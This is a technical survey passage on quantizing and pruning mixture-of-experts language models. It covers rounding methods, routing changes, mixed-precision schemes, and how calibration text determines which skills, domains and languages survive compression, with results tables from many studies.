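Pruning experts seems worthwhile only when 4-bit quantization doesn't save enough space, though the evidence here comes from one model and one coding test. Lasby and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on EvalPlus, where the original model scored 81.4. Quantizing it to 4 bits reduced the file to a quarter of its original size and the score to 80.5. Pruning half the experts at 16 bits reduced the file to half its original size and the score to 78.0. Doing both reduced the file to an eighth of its original size and the score to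 77.6, while 2-bit quantization to about the same size reduced the score to 28.6.

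## Quantizing experts

The good 4-bit copy and the bad 2-bit copy in the coding test just described both come from rounding the model's weights. The quality of a copy depends on how the software chooses the rounding and, in an MoE model, on how much text each expert processes during that step.

### Scales, zero points and groups

Post-training quantization starts from a finished model and replaces each weight with a small integer code. Four bits allow 16 codes, and two bits allow four. The software divides each row of a weight matrix into groups, often of 128 weights, and stores two more numbers per group. The scale *s* is the distance between neighboring levels, and the zero point *z* is the code that stands for zero. For a weight *w* and *b* bits, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProQuant*, give the standard formulas, here with codes that start at 0:

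$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b-1\big), \qquad \hat w = s\,(q - z)$$

Clamping moves an out-of-range code to the nearest allowed one. The model then computes with ŵ in place of *w*. An invented group of four weights shows the effect:

| Version | Scale | Zero point | Codes | Weights the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | −0.30, 0.05, 0.12, 0.60 |
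| 4 bits | 0.06 | 5 | 0, 6, 7, 15 | −0.30, 0.06, 0.12, 0.60 |
| 2 bits | 0.30 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | −0.30, 0, 0, 0.60 |

The two small weights round to zero at 2 bits. The quantization levels must span the full range of weights in a group, so one large weight makes rounding coarser for the other weights in the group. Smaller groups limit this effect but need more scales. In the MXFP4 format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which brings storage to 4.25 bits per weight.

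A label such as W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it runs). Formats that also use fewer bits for activations save computation as well as memory, but add a second source of error.

### How calibration text shapes the rounding

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, needs no text. But the nearest level isn't always the best one, because errors in different weights can cancel. GPTQ, the method that most of the studies below build on, looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep a matrix's output close to the original on the calibration set:

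$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert WX - \hat W X \rVert^2$$

*X* holds the inputs that reached the weight matrix when the calibration text ran through the model. GPTQ rounds one column at a time, then adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. It calculates the size of each adjustment using the matrix 2*XX*ᵀ, which describes how the inputs vary together.

Suppose a row has two weights of 0.4, the only available levels are 0 and 1, and the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text. When both inputs are 1, the exact output is 0.8. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0, so it outputs 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the lost 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1, so it outputs 1. In other text, the first input might be 0 and the second 1. The exact output is then 0.4, but GPTQ still outputs 1, which is further off than round-to-nearest's 0.

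AWQ, another common method, reduces the rounding error on weights that multiply large inputs. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, so their product is unchanged apart from rounding error. The calibration text determines which weights are scaled and by how much.

### Experts with too little text

In an MoE model, an expert's matrices receive only the calibration tokens that the router sends to that expert, whereas in a dense model every token passes through every matrix. *GEMQ* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 128 calibration sequences of 2,048 tokens, a common amount. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that gives the average expert about 16,400 tokens, but the router selects some experts much more often than others. If the less-used half of the experts gets 5.5% of the selections, as Chakrabarti and colleagues found on Wikipedia text, those experts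 average about 1,800 tokens each.

An expert's input in this model has 2,048 entries. If an expert receives fewer calibration tokens than that, the tokens can't cover every direction in its input space, and GPTQ's objective doesn't penalize errors in the missing directions. The software usually adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable, but this doesn't replace the missing data. Some experts may receive no tokens, and for these Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used plain rounding. A checkpoint with "GPTQ" in its name can therefore contain experts that GPTQ never fitted, probably the ones that handle material missing from the calibration text.

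More calibration text helps, and so does choosing text that uses the experts more evenly. Developers can also run every expert on every calibration token. This gives each expert plenty of data, though much of it is text that the router would never send to that expert.

### A different expert runs

Rounding errors slightly change the hidden states, which the router uses to score experts. In this invented example, a router selects two of three experts. The hidden state has two entries, and each expert's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that expert's router weights.

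| Expert | Router weights | Score with hidden state (1.00, 0.50) | Score with hidden state (1.03, 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60, 0.60 | 1.900 | 1.924 |
| B | 0.90, 0.82 | 1.310 | 1.304 |
| C | 1.10, 0.38 | 1.290 | 1.308 |

The original model produces the first hidden state and runs experts A and B. Quantizing an earlier layer gives the same token the second hidden state. B and C, which were 0.02 apart, swap places in the ranking, so A and C run even though the router itself has not changed. With renormalization, B's gate weight was 0.36 and C's is 0.35, so the layer gives almost the same weight to a different expert. If the three experts' outputs each have length 2 and lie at right angles to each other, the layer's output, which had length 1.5, moves by 1.0. If B and C would have produced nearly the same output for this token, the layer's output hardly moves.

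In real models, the last selected expert often scores only slightly higher than the first rejected one. Felicio measured this gap in OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B and found a median between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and text. Quantizing to 4 bits changed the set of selected experts for 40 to 57% of token-layer pairs, even though the router stayed at 16 bits.

Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (*Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, 2026) quantized three models with bitsandbytes, a widely used library, ran 100 exam-style prompts, and counted how many experts changed. Loss here is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token.

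| Model | Experts selected | Swapped at 8 bits | Swapped at 4 bits | Rise in loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.058 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B swapped the most experts, but OLMoE's loss rose the most. Within OLMoE, nearly all the swaps were between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts.

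### How much damage the swaps do

Sakthivel and colleagues recorded which experts the 4-bit OLMoE selected and forced the original model to use them, to separate the effect of wrong experts from that of inexact weights. The original model's loss rose from 2.2767 to 2.2790. The 4-bit model's loss was 2.3633, so the swaps accounted for only 2.7% of the increase in loss from quantization. The researchers conclude that a token's eighth- and ninth-best experts have nearly the same effect.

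The result is different at very low precision. *MoBiE* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on models compressed to about 1.1 bits per weight. Forcing the original OLMoE to follow the compressed model's routing raised its perplexity from 6.65 to 10.83, while the compressed model had a perplexity of 15.49. Sakthivel and colleagues measured loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale routing alone produces 58% of the increase.

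The reverse test restores the original routing in the compressed model. Deng and colleagues tried this on Mixtral-8x7B at 1.5 bits, where compression had sent over 40% of tokens to different experts. Restoring the routing lowered perplexity only from 9.66 to 9.29, compared with 3.84 for the original model. The percentages below for Deng and Zhao come from converting their perplexities to losses.

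| Study | Model and precision | Intervention | Effect of routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakthivel and colleagues | OLMoE, 4 bits | Original weights, compressed model's routing | 2.7% of the rise in loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 1.1 bits | Original weights, compressed model's routing | 58% and 61% of the rise in loss |
| Felicio | OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4 bits | Compressed weights, original routing | 7–15% of changes in the most likely next token |
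| Deng and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B, 1.5 bits | Compressed weights, original routing | 4% of the rise in loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 1.1 bits | Compressed weights, original routing | 20% and 19% of the rise in loss |

Bad routing can badly harm a good model, but restoring good routing helps a badly rounded model much less, because rounding also damages the right experts. At 4 bits, rounding errors in the weights seem to matter more than changes in which experts are selected. At 8 bits, Felicio found that routing accounted for 48 to 66% of the changes in the most likely next token, but there are far fewer changes than at 4 bits, and some may be exact ties.

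### Methods that protect routing

Even so, rounding that takes the router into account can produce a better quantized model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models*, started from AutoRound, which learns the rounding by minimizing each block's output error on calibration text. Their method, VSRAQ, also penalizes changes to the selected experts' scores, their order, or the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one. It adds no overhead when the model runs.

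| Model and format | Copy | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-Open-100B | Original | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| 4-bit weights only | AutoRound | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| | VSRAQ | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | AutoRound | 61.8 | 75.6 |
| | VSRAQ | 64.4 | 75.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | Original | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | AutoRound | 69.1 | 70.0 |
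| | VSRAQ | 70.9 | 70.2 |

The format made a bigger difference than the routing penalty. In the format with 4-bit activations (NVFP4), Solar quantized with AutoRound lost about 12 points on tests where it writes out its reasoning, but little more than one point on multiple choice. The multiple-choice scores alone would have made the two 4-bit copies look nearly equivalent.

Preserving every routing decision may be unnecessary. *Two papers discussing quantization methods specialized for MoE LLMs* (2026), a blog post on related work by Nota AI, the company behind VSRAQ, reports that many tokens change experts with almost no change in the model's output. One of the company's methods corrects routing only for tokens whose output did change, about 49% at 4 bits, and generally performs as well as or better than correcting it for all tokens.

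Keeping the router at 16 bits takes little extra memory, since routers typically make up less than 0.04% of a model's parameters. It doesn't prevent most routing changes, because they start earlier in the model. When Sakthivel and colleagues exempted OLMoE's routers from 4-bit rounding, routing changes fell by 20%, but quantization raised the loss by 0.098 instead of 0.087. That difference is small and comes from one model and one library, so it's hardly a reason to quantize routers. It does show that keeping routing closer to the original model's doesn't always improve predictions.

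Deng and colleagues retrain the routers after quantization to suit the damaged experts instead of imitating the original. On Mixtral at 1.5 bits, this lowered perplexity from 9.66 to 7.69. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) argues for recalibrating routers after pruning and merging as well. Recalibration risks biasing the router toward whichever experts suit the calibration text.

### Different precision for different experts

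Below 4 bits, makers often give some experts more bits than others. Attention usually stays at 4 bits or more, since it is a small part of the model and every token passes through it. Deng and colleagues estimate how much the model's loss would rise if expert *i* had *j* bits:

$$\Delta L_{ij} \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m g_m^2\,(\Delta z_{ij,m})^2\Big]$$

Here Δ*z* is the change in the layer's output, *m* indexes its entries, and *g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on each entry. An optimization program gives each expert 1, 2 or 3 bits to minimize the total estimated rise in loss within the memory budget. Because the estimates are comparable across layers, sensitive layers can get more bits than others. Sakthivel and colleagues found that quantizing only the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers raised the loss 91% as much as quantizing all 16.

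Chen and colleagues use a different cost. In the notation of the pruning scores, with *f_i^b* for expert *i* stored at *b* bits, it is

$$C_{i,b} = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{x \in X_i} w_i(x)\, \lVert f_i(x) - f_i^{\,b}(x) \rVert$$

Their program can also assign zero bits to an expert, which deletes it. The second term then disappears, leaving the REAP score. The program assigns each expert 0, 2 or 3 bits, so at an average of 2 bits, deleting one expert lets two others go from 2 bits to 3.

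That list omits 1 bit on purpose. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the copy made with 0, 2 and 3 bits averaged about 74 on six tests that require written answers, compared with 68.5 for 1, 2 and 3 bits and 67.0 for all four options. An optimizer with more options should do at least as well, so the formula it minimizes must underestimate the damage from 1-bit experts. A 1-bit expert can do more harm than a deleted one because it keeps receiving tokens that would otherwise go to the next-ranked expert.

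A third approach gives more bits to experts that learned rarer features. Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, identify these as the experts whose router weights grew or shrank least during training. A rule based on how often the router selects an expert could easily give these experts fewer bits.

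### Two bits and below

The usual quick tests are least reliable here. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of storing the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B at an average of 2 bits, with attention at 4:

| Copy | Perplexity | Multiple choice | Six written tests | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.26 | 75.9 | 80.9 | 95.4 |
| GPTQ, 2 bits for every expert | 9.83 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 76.0 |
| GEMQ | 8.22 | 72.8 | 50.4 | 18.2 |
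| ProQuant | 8.94 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 90.2 |

GEMQ, Deng and colleagues' method, has the best perplexity and multiple-choice score of the three compressed copies but solves fewer than a fifth of the math problems. These scores come from the makers of a rival method, so they call for some caution. However, two other mixed-precision methods also averaged about 50 on the written tests without retraining the router, so router training can't be the whole explanation for the low scores.

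How much accuracy a model loses when quantized depends partly on the calibration text. Deng and colleagues tested Mixtral at 2.5 bits on grade-school math problems. It solved 31.8% after calibration on web text and 42.3% after they added math problems to the calibration text, compared with 57.8% for the original model.

The ProQuant copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 67.3 on the written tests at an average of 1.5 bits. The same treatment hurt the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B more, cutting its MATH-500 score from 93.6 to 40.2. Zhao and colleagues' MoBiE copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at about 1.1 bits, averaged 57.6 on seven tests, against 70.1 for the original. None of the seven requires a written answer, so it is unclear whether the copy can produce one.

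Published results for the same model and nominal quantization method can differ greatly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 2-bit GPTQ, Zhao and colleagues report a perplexity of about 20,000, while Deng and colleagues report 10.97. The label "2-bit GPTQ" doesn't specify the group size or whether attention is also quantized to 2 bits, and either could have a very large effect. Deng and colleagues used groups of 128 and kept attention at 4 bits.

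### Checkpoints that developers release at low precision

Some developers release their models already quantized. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company post-trained both models with the MoE weights in MXFP4. The other layers are at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's catalog page for *gpt-oss-20b*. Converting such a checkpoint to 16 bits stores the same rounded values in a wider format and does not recover the precision lost in rounding.

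The 4-bit Kimi-K2 that Lasby and colleagues pruned was a compressed copy of the original model. For the later K2 Thinking, the Kimi team used quantization-aware training during post-training and stored the MoE weights as 4-bit integers (INT4). In this kind of training, the model computes with rounded weights while the software updates full-precision versions of them, so the model can learn weights that still work well after rounding. The team said it did this because models that reason at length often lose a lot of performance from ordinary quantization. All the benchmark scores in its announcement are for the INT4 model. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 also quantizes activations, to 8 bits.

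Felicio measured how much quantization-aware training can help, though on dense Gemma 3 models. Google's quantization-aware versions changed the most likely next token 23 to 45% less often than ordinary rounding to the same 4-bit format did.

For K2 Thinking, Kimi K3 and the gpt-oss models, the 4-bit file is the original model, so a study that uses it needs no correction for compression. This does not apply to the following third-party conversions, which round weights that were already rounded. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* converts official 4-bit weights using round-to-nearest and also reduces the activations to 4 bits. Its model card lists 89.05% on MMLU, against 89.62% for the official release, but MMLU is multiple-choice, and Solar's multiple-choice results barely changed when it lost 12 points on written answers. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reduces Kimi K3 to 2.5 bits, mostly in groups of 512 weights.

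### Why merging needs a second rounding

Each expert in a quantized checkpoint has its own codes, scales and zero points, so pruning some experts leaves the stored data of the others unchanged. But pruning changes the inputs to experts in later layers, and GPTQ fitted the rounding of those experts' weights to the inputs they had before pruning.

Merging can't work on the codes directly, because the weight a code represents depends on its scale. Suppose two experts have zero points of 0. In one, a weight has code 1 and scale 0.10, so it equals 0.10. In the other, the matching weight has code 7 and scale 0.02, so it equals 0.14. Their average is 0.12, but averaging the codes and scales separately gives 4 × 0.06, or 0.24, which is twice as much. Even with equal scales, averaging can produce a number that isn't a valid code, such as 2.5 from codes 2 and 3.

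To merge quantized experts, the maker therefore has to turn the codes back into ordinary numbers, average those, choose new scales and round again. The merged expert carries what is left of the first rounding error, plus a second error from the new rounding. Some methods also reorder neurons before averaging. Each row of an expert's last matrix runs across the neurons, so reordering them mixes weights from groups with different scales.

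### Choices and checks

1. **The starting file.** If the developer released the model at low precision, that file is the one to use, or at least to compare against. Otherwise the maker should start from the 16-bit weights and not from someone else's quantized copy.
2. **The format.** A useful description lists the bits for routed experts, shared experts, attention, router and activations separately, and gives the group size. For a model that has to write long answers, 4-bit activations need more testing than 4-bit weights.
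3. **The calibration set.** A script can count the tokens that each expert receives in each layer. Experts with fewer tokens than their input has entries need more text or a different method.
4. **The size of the result.** For gpt-oss-20b, 19.12 billion MoE weights at 4.25 bits and 1.8 billion others at 16 bits come to 12.8 GiB, which is the size OpenAI lists. Sakthivel and colleagues found that newer versions of a popular model library pack the experts in a form that bitsandbytes skips, without any error message. The "4-bit" model then has full-precision experts. A study that used it would find quantization harmless for the wrong reason.
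5. **Next-token predictions.** Running both models over the same text shows how often their most likely next token differs. Where a report gives only a summary statistic, total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, is the easiest to interpret. In Felicio's tests on the two MoE models, the share of changed tokens was typically 0.99 to 1.21 times the total variation. The more common KL divergence doesn't convert so simply, and the same value can mean several times as many changes on one model and text as on another.
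6. **Long answers.** Both models should write complete solutions to math and coding problems, because a copy can pass every other check and fail here. A few hundred multiple-choice questions are too few even to detect ordinary damage: with limited samples, Sakthivel and colleagues could not distinguish the 4-bit OLMoE's accuracy from the original's, although its loss had clearly risen. Refusal needs prompts of its own, since none of these checks includes a harmful request.

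## Calibration data and the uneven loss of knowledge

Pruning and merging methods, and most quantization methods, rely on measurements of how a model behaves on a calibration set. An ability that the set never exercises survives only if it happens to depend on the same experts as one that the set does exercise. The compressed model can therefore lose one skill, subject or language almost completely while its average score barely changes.

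### How the calibration text picks the survivors

Suppose a layer has 128 experts, the router selects eight per token, and one expert handles a fifth of all code tokens and almost nothing else. The average expert handles 6.25% of tokens. If 1% of the calibration text is code, the code expert handles about 0.2% of tokens, and a frequency score ranks it near the bottom of the layer. If half the text is code, the same expert handles about 10% of tokens and ranks above the average.

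A score averaged over only the tokens routed to an expert, like REAP's, depends less on the calibration mix. In a set of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 0.2% is still about 4,200 tokens, which may be enough to show that the expert's output is large.

Lasby and colleagues compared copies calibrated on code with copies calibrated on C4, the collection of web pages. These are their scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter of its experts gone:

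| Copy | Coding, code-calibrated | Coding, web-calibrated | Multiple choice, code-calibrated | Multiple choice, web-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 55.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Frequency | 55.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| EAN | 55.4 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| REAP | 55.1 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| M-SMoE | 53.7 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| HC-SMoE | 50.5 | 52.9 | 67.4 | 64.1 |

Three of the web-calibrated copies scored zero on code but had the best multiple-choice scores of all ten copies, so someone who looked only at multiple choice would have picked one of them.

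The pattern fits the arithmetic above, since frequency, EAN and M-SMoE all favor experts that the calibration text uses often. REAP's averaging gives only partial protection. With half the experts removed, REAP scored 21.7 on code when calibrated on web text and 54.1 when calibrated on code. On ERNIE-4.5, with only 25% of the experts removed, REAP scored 13.3 on code with web calibration and 51.2 with code calibration. Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer, lost much less from the mismatch (23.0 against 26.3), perhaps because each of its experts serves more subjects.

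Calibration on matching text can preserve a skill very well while other skills decline. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that a math-calibrated copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts removed solved 89.8% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 89.1% for the original. In *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), a half-size copy of OLMoE calibrated on GSM8K kept 97% of the original's score on those problems, but its multiple-choice score was 54.0, compared with the original's 66.8.

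In models that read images, the calibration data also affects which abilities pruning damages. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces poor chart reading in pruned copies of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 to a calibration set made up mostly of natural photographs. A mixed set raised the half-size Qwen3-VL's chart score by 13.9 points without a substantial loss on the other tests.

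### What an average conceals

Even two tests of the same skill can give different results. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after REAP removed 30% of their experts. The copies differ only in the calibration text used. HumanEval and MBPP are both sets of short programming problems.

| Calibration text | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of the two | Hard math |
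|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 71.3 | 14.8 | 43.1 | 53.9 |
| C4 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 40.3 | 29.7 |

The two copies have similar average scores but fail on different tests. Calibrating on code alone improved the MBPP score but not the HumanEval score, which was highest after calibrating on math. A calibration set's subject is therefore a poor guide to which abilities it will preserve. Each copy comes from a single calibration run, and some of the difference in scores may reflect how a copy formats its answers more than how well it programs.

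Easy tests can hide a loss in the same way. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed a quarter of Gemma 4's experts with REAP, its GSM8K score fell only from 96.4 to 95.6, but its score on a math competition fell from 75.6 to 35.6. Their own method, MESA, kept the competition score at 72.2. MESA doesn't work well on every model, though. On Mixtral, it cut MMLU accuracy from 68.5 to 38.5, while REAP cut it only to 64.3.

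### A test in medicine

All these results are about whether a copy can still do a task. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, also asked how often a pruned copy makes things up. They pruned GPT-OSS 20B (32 experts per layer), Qwen3 30B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (128 each), and Qwen3.6 35B (256). They chose which experts to remove either at random or by one of five scores: frequency, summed gate weights, EAN, REAP, and a version of EASY-EP that also accounts for how far the layer turns each token's hidden state. They removed experts in steps of 12.5%.

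The researchers drew three calibration sets of 128 examples each from MedINST, a collection of biomedical tasks. They pruned separately with each set, so their results show how much the choice of examples matters.

They measured usefulness on written biomedical tasks, such as translation and question answering, and on medical multiple-choice exams. To test reliability, they had the models summarize reports of randomized trials and write related-work sections from the abstracts of scientific papers. Three other models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) then judged whether each text was faithful to its source and compared it with the original model's text for unsupported content, omissions, repetition and overall agreement with the source. The judges agreed moderately, with scores of 0.52 on faithfulness and 0.46 on the comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1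 is perfect agreement.

#### Inside the calibration domain

On written biomedical tasks, models pruned with any of the five scores performed fairly close to the originals after losing half their experts. When half the experts were deleted at random instead, the models lost between 18.8% (Qwen3.6) and 75.1% (GPT-OSS) of their original performance. Qwen3.6 kept 96.7% of its performance even after pruning with REAP removed three quarters of its experts.

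Some of the exam results look suspiciously high. The half-size Qwen3.6 copy made with EASY-EP reached 106.8% of the original's average. On the professional medicine exam, the original scored 61.4 and the copy 92.6. Removing experts is unlikely to have added medical knowledge, so the original probably scored low for some other reason, such as the format of its answers.

The effect on reliability varied more between models. With EASY-EP, GPT-OSS hallucinated in 10.5% of its related-work sections at 37.5% pruning and in 17.3% at 50%, although it kept 96.9% of its performance on written tasks. Nemotron's hallucination rate rose from 20.1% unpruned to 44.7% at 50% pruning. The two Qwen models' rates stayed close to the originals' at that ratio.

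Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS's early decline to its having only 32 experts, so that each holds a larger part of the model. That is plausible, but Nemotron also did badly, and it has 128 experts. The researchers suspect the cause there is Nemotron's unusual design, which combines attention with another type of layer called Mamba. GPT-OSS also has the unusually even routing that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues described, which makes its experts harder to rank. Four models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

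The usual automatic measures of summary quality did not reflect the change. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference text, was 0.100 for the original GPT-OSS and 0.102 for the half-size copy, even though the copy hallucinated more and repeated itself.

Comparing copies with the original model can also mislead. At 50% pruning, judges found more unsupported content in Qwen3.6's text than in the original's about half the time. At 75% pruning, this fell to 20% of the time, even though the share of texts with hallucinations rose from 11.9% to 17.9%. The texts had also shrunk to an average of 97 words, compared with 205 for the original, which left less room for errors.

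A dangerous error can be as small as one wrong letter in a unit. After pruning removed a quarter of its experts, Qwen3 changed a concentration of 3.8 ng/ml to 3.8 mg/ml, which is a million times higher. Only one of the three judges noticed. This single case can't establish that pruning caused the error, since full models also make such mistakes.

It does fit a weakness in the judging. Three doctoral students rated 30 of the texts for comparison. They agreed well with the model judges on faithfulness for moderately and heavily pruned copies (0.74 and 0.64), but only at chance level (0.006) for copies that had lost a quarter of their experts or less. The last figure comes from only eight texts, and this kind of statistic is unstable when nearly all texts are faithful. Still, the finding that light pruning is harmless relies on model judges that nobody has shown to be accurate on lightly pruned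 copies.

#### Outside it

The same medically calibrated copies did far worse on general tests. These are scores with half the experts removed:

| Model | Copy | Code (HumanEval) | Math (GSM8K) | Following instructions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Original | 93.9 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| | REAP | 0.8 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| | EAN | 88.2 | 83.6 | 71.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | Original | 97.0 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
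| | REAP | 3.9 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| | EAN | 78.0 | 86.2 | 77.6 | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS | Original | 81.7 | 5.6 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| | REAP | 1.2 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 65.6 |
| | EAN | 7.3 | 0.1 | 25.2 | 53.4 |

In Lasby and colleagues' comparison, REAP preserved Qwen3's coding ability when calibrated on web text, and EAN did not. Here, EAN preserved it and REAP did not, but EAN did worse on the medical exams, where it trailed the best score by 23.7% on average. Evidently, the choice of pruning score can't make up for calibration text that leaves out a skill, and which score copes better depends on the text.

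Removing an eighth of GPT-OSS's experts lowered its general performance by 32.4%. This figure is hard to interpret because the unpruned model solved 5.6% of GSM8K in this setup, compared with 88.9% in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' tests. The average appears to weight the four tests equally and measure each relative to the unpruned model's score, so a collapse on GSM8K alone could account for up to 25 of the 32.4 points.

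Hallucination also increased at lower pruning levels outside medicine. When GPT-OSS summarized news stories, its hallucination rate rose from 1.3% to 11.1% at 37.5% pruning. Qwen3.6 showed no similar rise until 62.5% pruning, when its rate was 12.2%, compared with 2.7% in the original model. The news test used only 50 documents, so the low rates are imprecise.

Adding general text to the calibration set helped at moderate pruning. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed EASY-EP scores separately on 128 medical and 128 general examples and averaged them. With half its experts left, Qwen3.6 then kept 91.5% of its general performance, up from 68.9% without the general examples, and its medical scores hardly changed. With a quarter of its experts left, the mix raised general performance from 38.7% to 59.7% but doubled hallucination in the related-work sections, from 17.9% to 35.8%. A quarter of the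 experts seems to be too few to serve both domains, so a broader mix spreads the losses across them.

The researchers also quantized the half-size medical copy to 4 bits, using the same medical text. Its medical results stayed about the same. On news, its hallucination rate rose from 3.1% to 7.8%. That increase is within the noise of so small a test, but the judges also preferred its summaries for agreement with the source less often (41% of the time instead of 65%).

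### Languages with little text

The clearest test on a smaller language is Rasymas and Kvedaras's *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026). They pruned four models with REAP, calibrating on English text, Lithuanian text or an even mix. The text came from either Wikipedia or European Parliament proceedings, which have the same content in both languages.

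When a quarter of the experts were removed using English calibration data, reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B calibrated on the English proceedings scored 93.3% in English, one point below the original model, and 22.3% in Lithuanian, no better than guessing among four answers. The same model's Lithuanian score fell less far, to 67.4%, with calibration on English Wikipedia, possibly because the foreign names in that text activated some of the relevant experts.

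Lithuanian calibration removed most of the loss. English comprehension was never significantly worse than with English calibration, and on average it was 2.5 points better, though English text prediction got slightly worse. The even mix worked almost as well for Lithuanian. But with half the experts removed, even the Lithuanian-calibrated copies lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian, and Gemma 4 collapsed.

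At 25% pruning, English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90 to 94% of the same experts, so the damage came from a small number of different choices. The experts that English calibration deleted had received 13.6% of the router's selections on English text and 20.2% on Lithuanian. Lithuanian depends on few experts in the last layers, where its eight busiest take 55 to 72% of selections, compared with 19 to 39% for English. English calibration deleted roughly one to three of Lithuanian's eight busiest experts in each of these layers. The link between deleted experts and lost accuracy is a correlation, because nobody put the experts back to see whether Lithuanian recovered.

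In the Lithuanian translations that English-calibrated copies finished after 25% of their experts were pruned, about a third of the words looked Lithuanian but did not appear in any reference translation or any output from before pruning. Some of these words may be rare but correct forms. With half the experts pruned, 59% of the translations contained more English words than Lithuanian ones.

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b using English calibration text and tested it in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. English calibration worked well at moderate pruning and did worse only when few experts remained. Both findings can be true, since all seven languages are widely written and a model has probably seen far more of them than of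 Lithuanian. But their tests may have missed some of the damage, because they used multiple-choice questions and the unpruned model scored only 56.3% on MMLU in their setup. That is lower than the pruned copies they compared it with and far below the 84% in other studies.

Calibrating on real traffic doesn't guarantee a good language mix either. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) calibrated on conversations from Hostinger, the web-hosting company where they work. Users wrote in dozens of languages, but every system prompt was in English, so at least 68% of the calibration text was English. After REAP removed a quarter of its experts, Qwen3-30B did as well as before on three classification and extraction tasks combined, but the share of its short marketing texts that passed the company's automatic judge fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Across the compressed models, most of the non-English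 texts that failed had copied an English opening phrase from the prompt.

### Whether rarely used experts hold unique knowledge

If a model stored certain facts only in some experts, deleting those experts would permanently erase the facts. Several findings suggest that models store some facts this way, but they don't establish it.

*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only the most-used 75% of experts lowered scores on math tests by more than 10%. *Finetuning MoE LLMs with Condenser Experts*, an anonymous paper on the same method, reports that the rarely used experts account for only about 10% of all selections. These experts clearly contribute something, but a lower math score doesn't show whether the model lost a fact or became slightly worse at calculation.

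Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, argue that routers favor common patterns and give low scores to specialized experts that hold rarer facts, so the model makes up an answer even though it contains the knowledge. If so, pruning experts by how rarely the router picks them would remove the ones that matter most for rare facts. Their argument doesn't rule out that a model could also hold a second, weaker copy of the same facts elsewhere.

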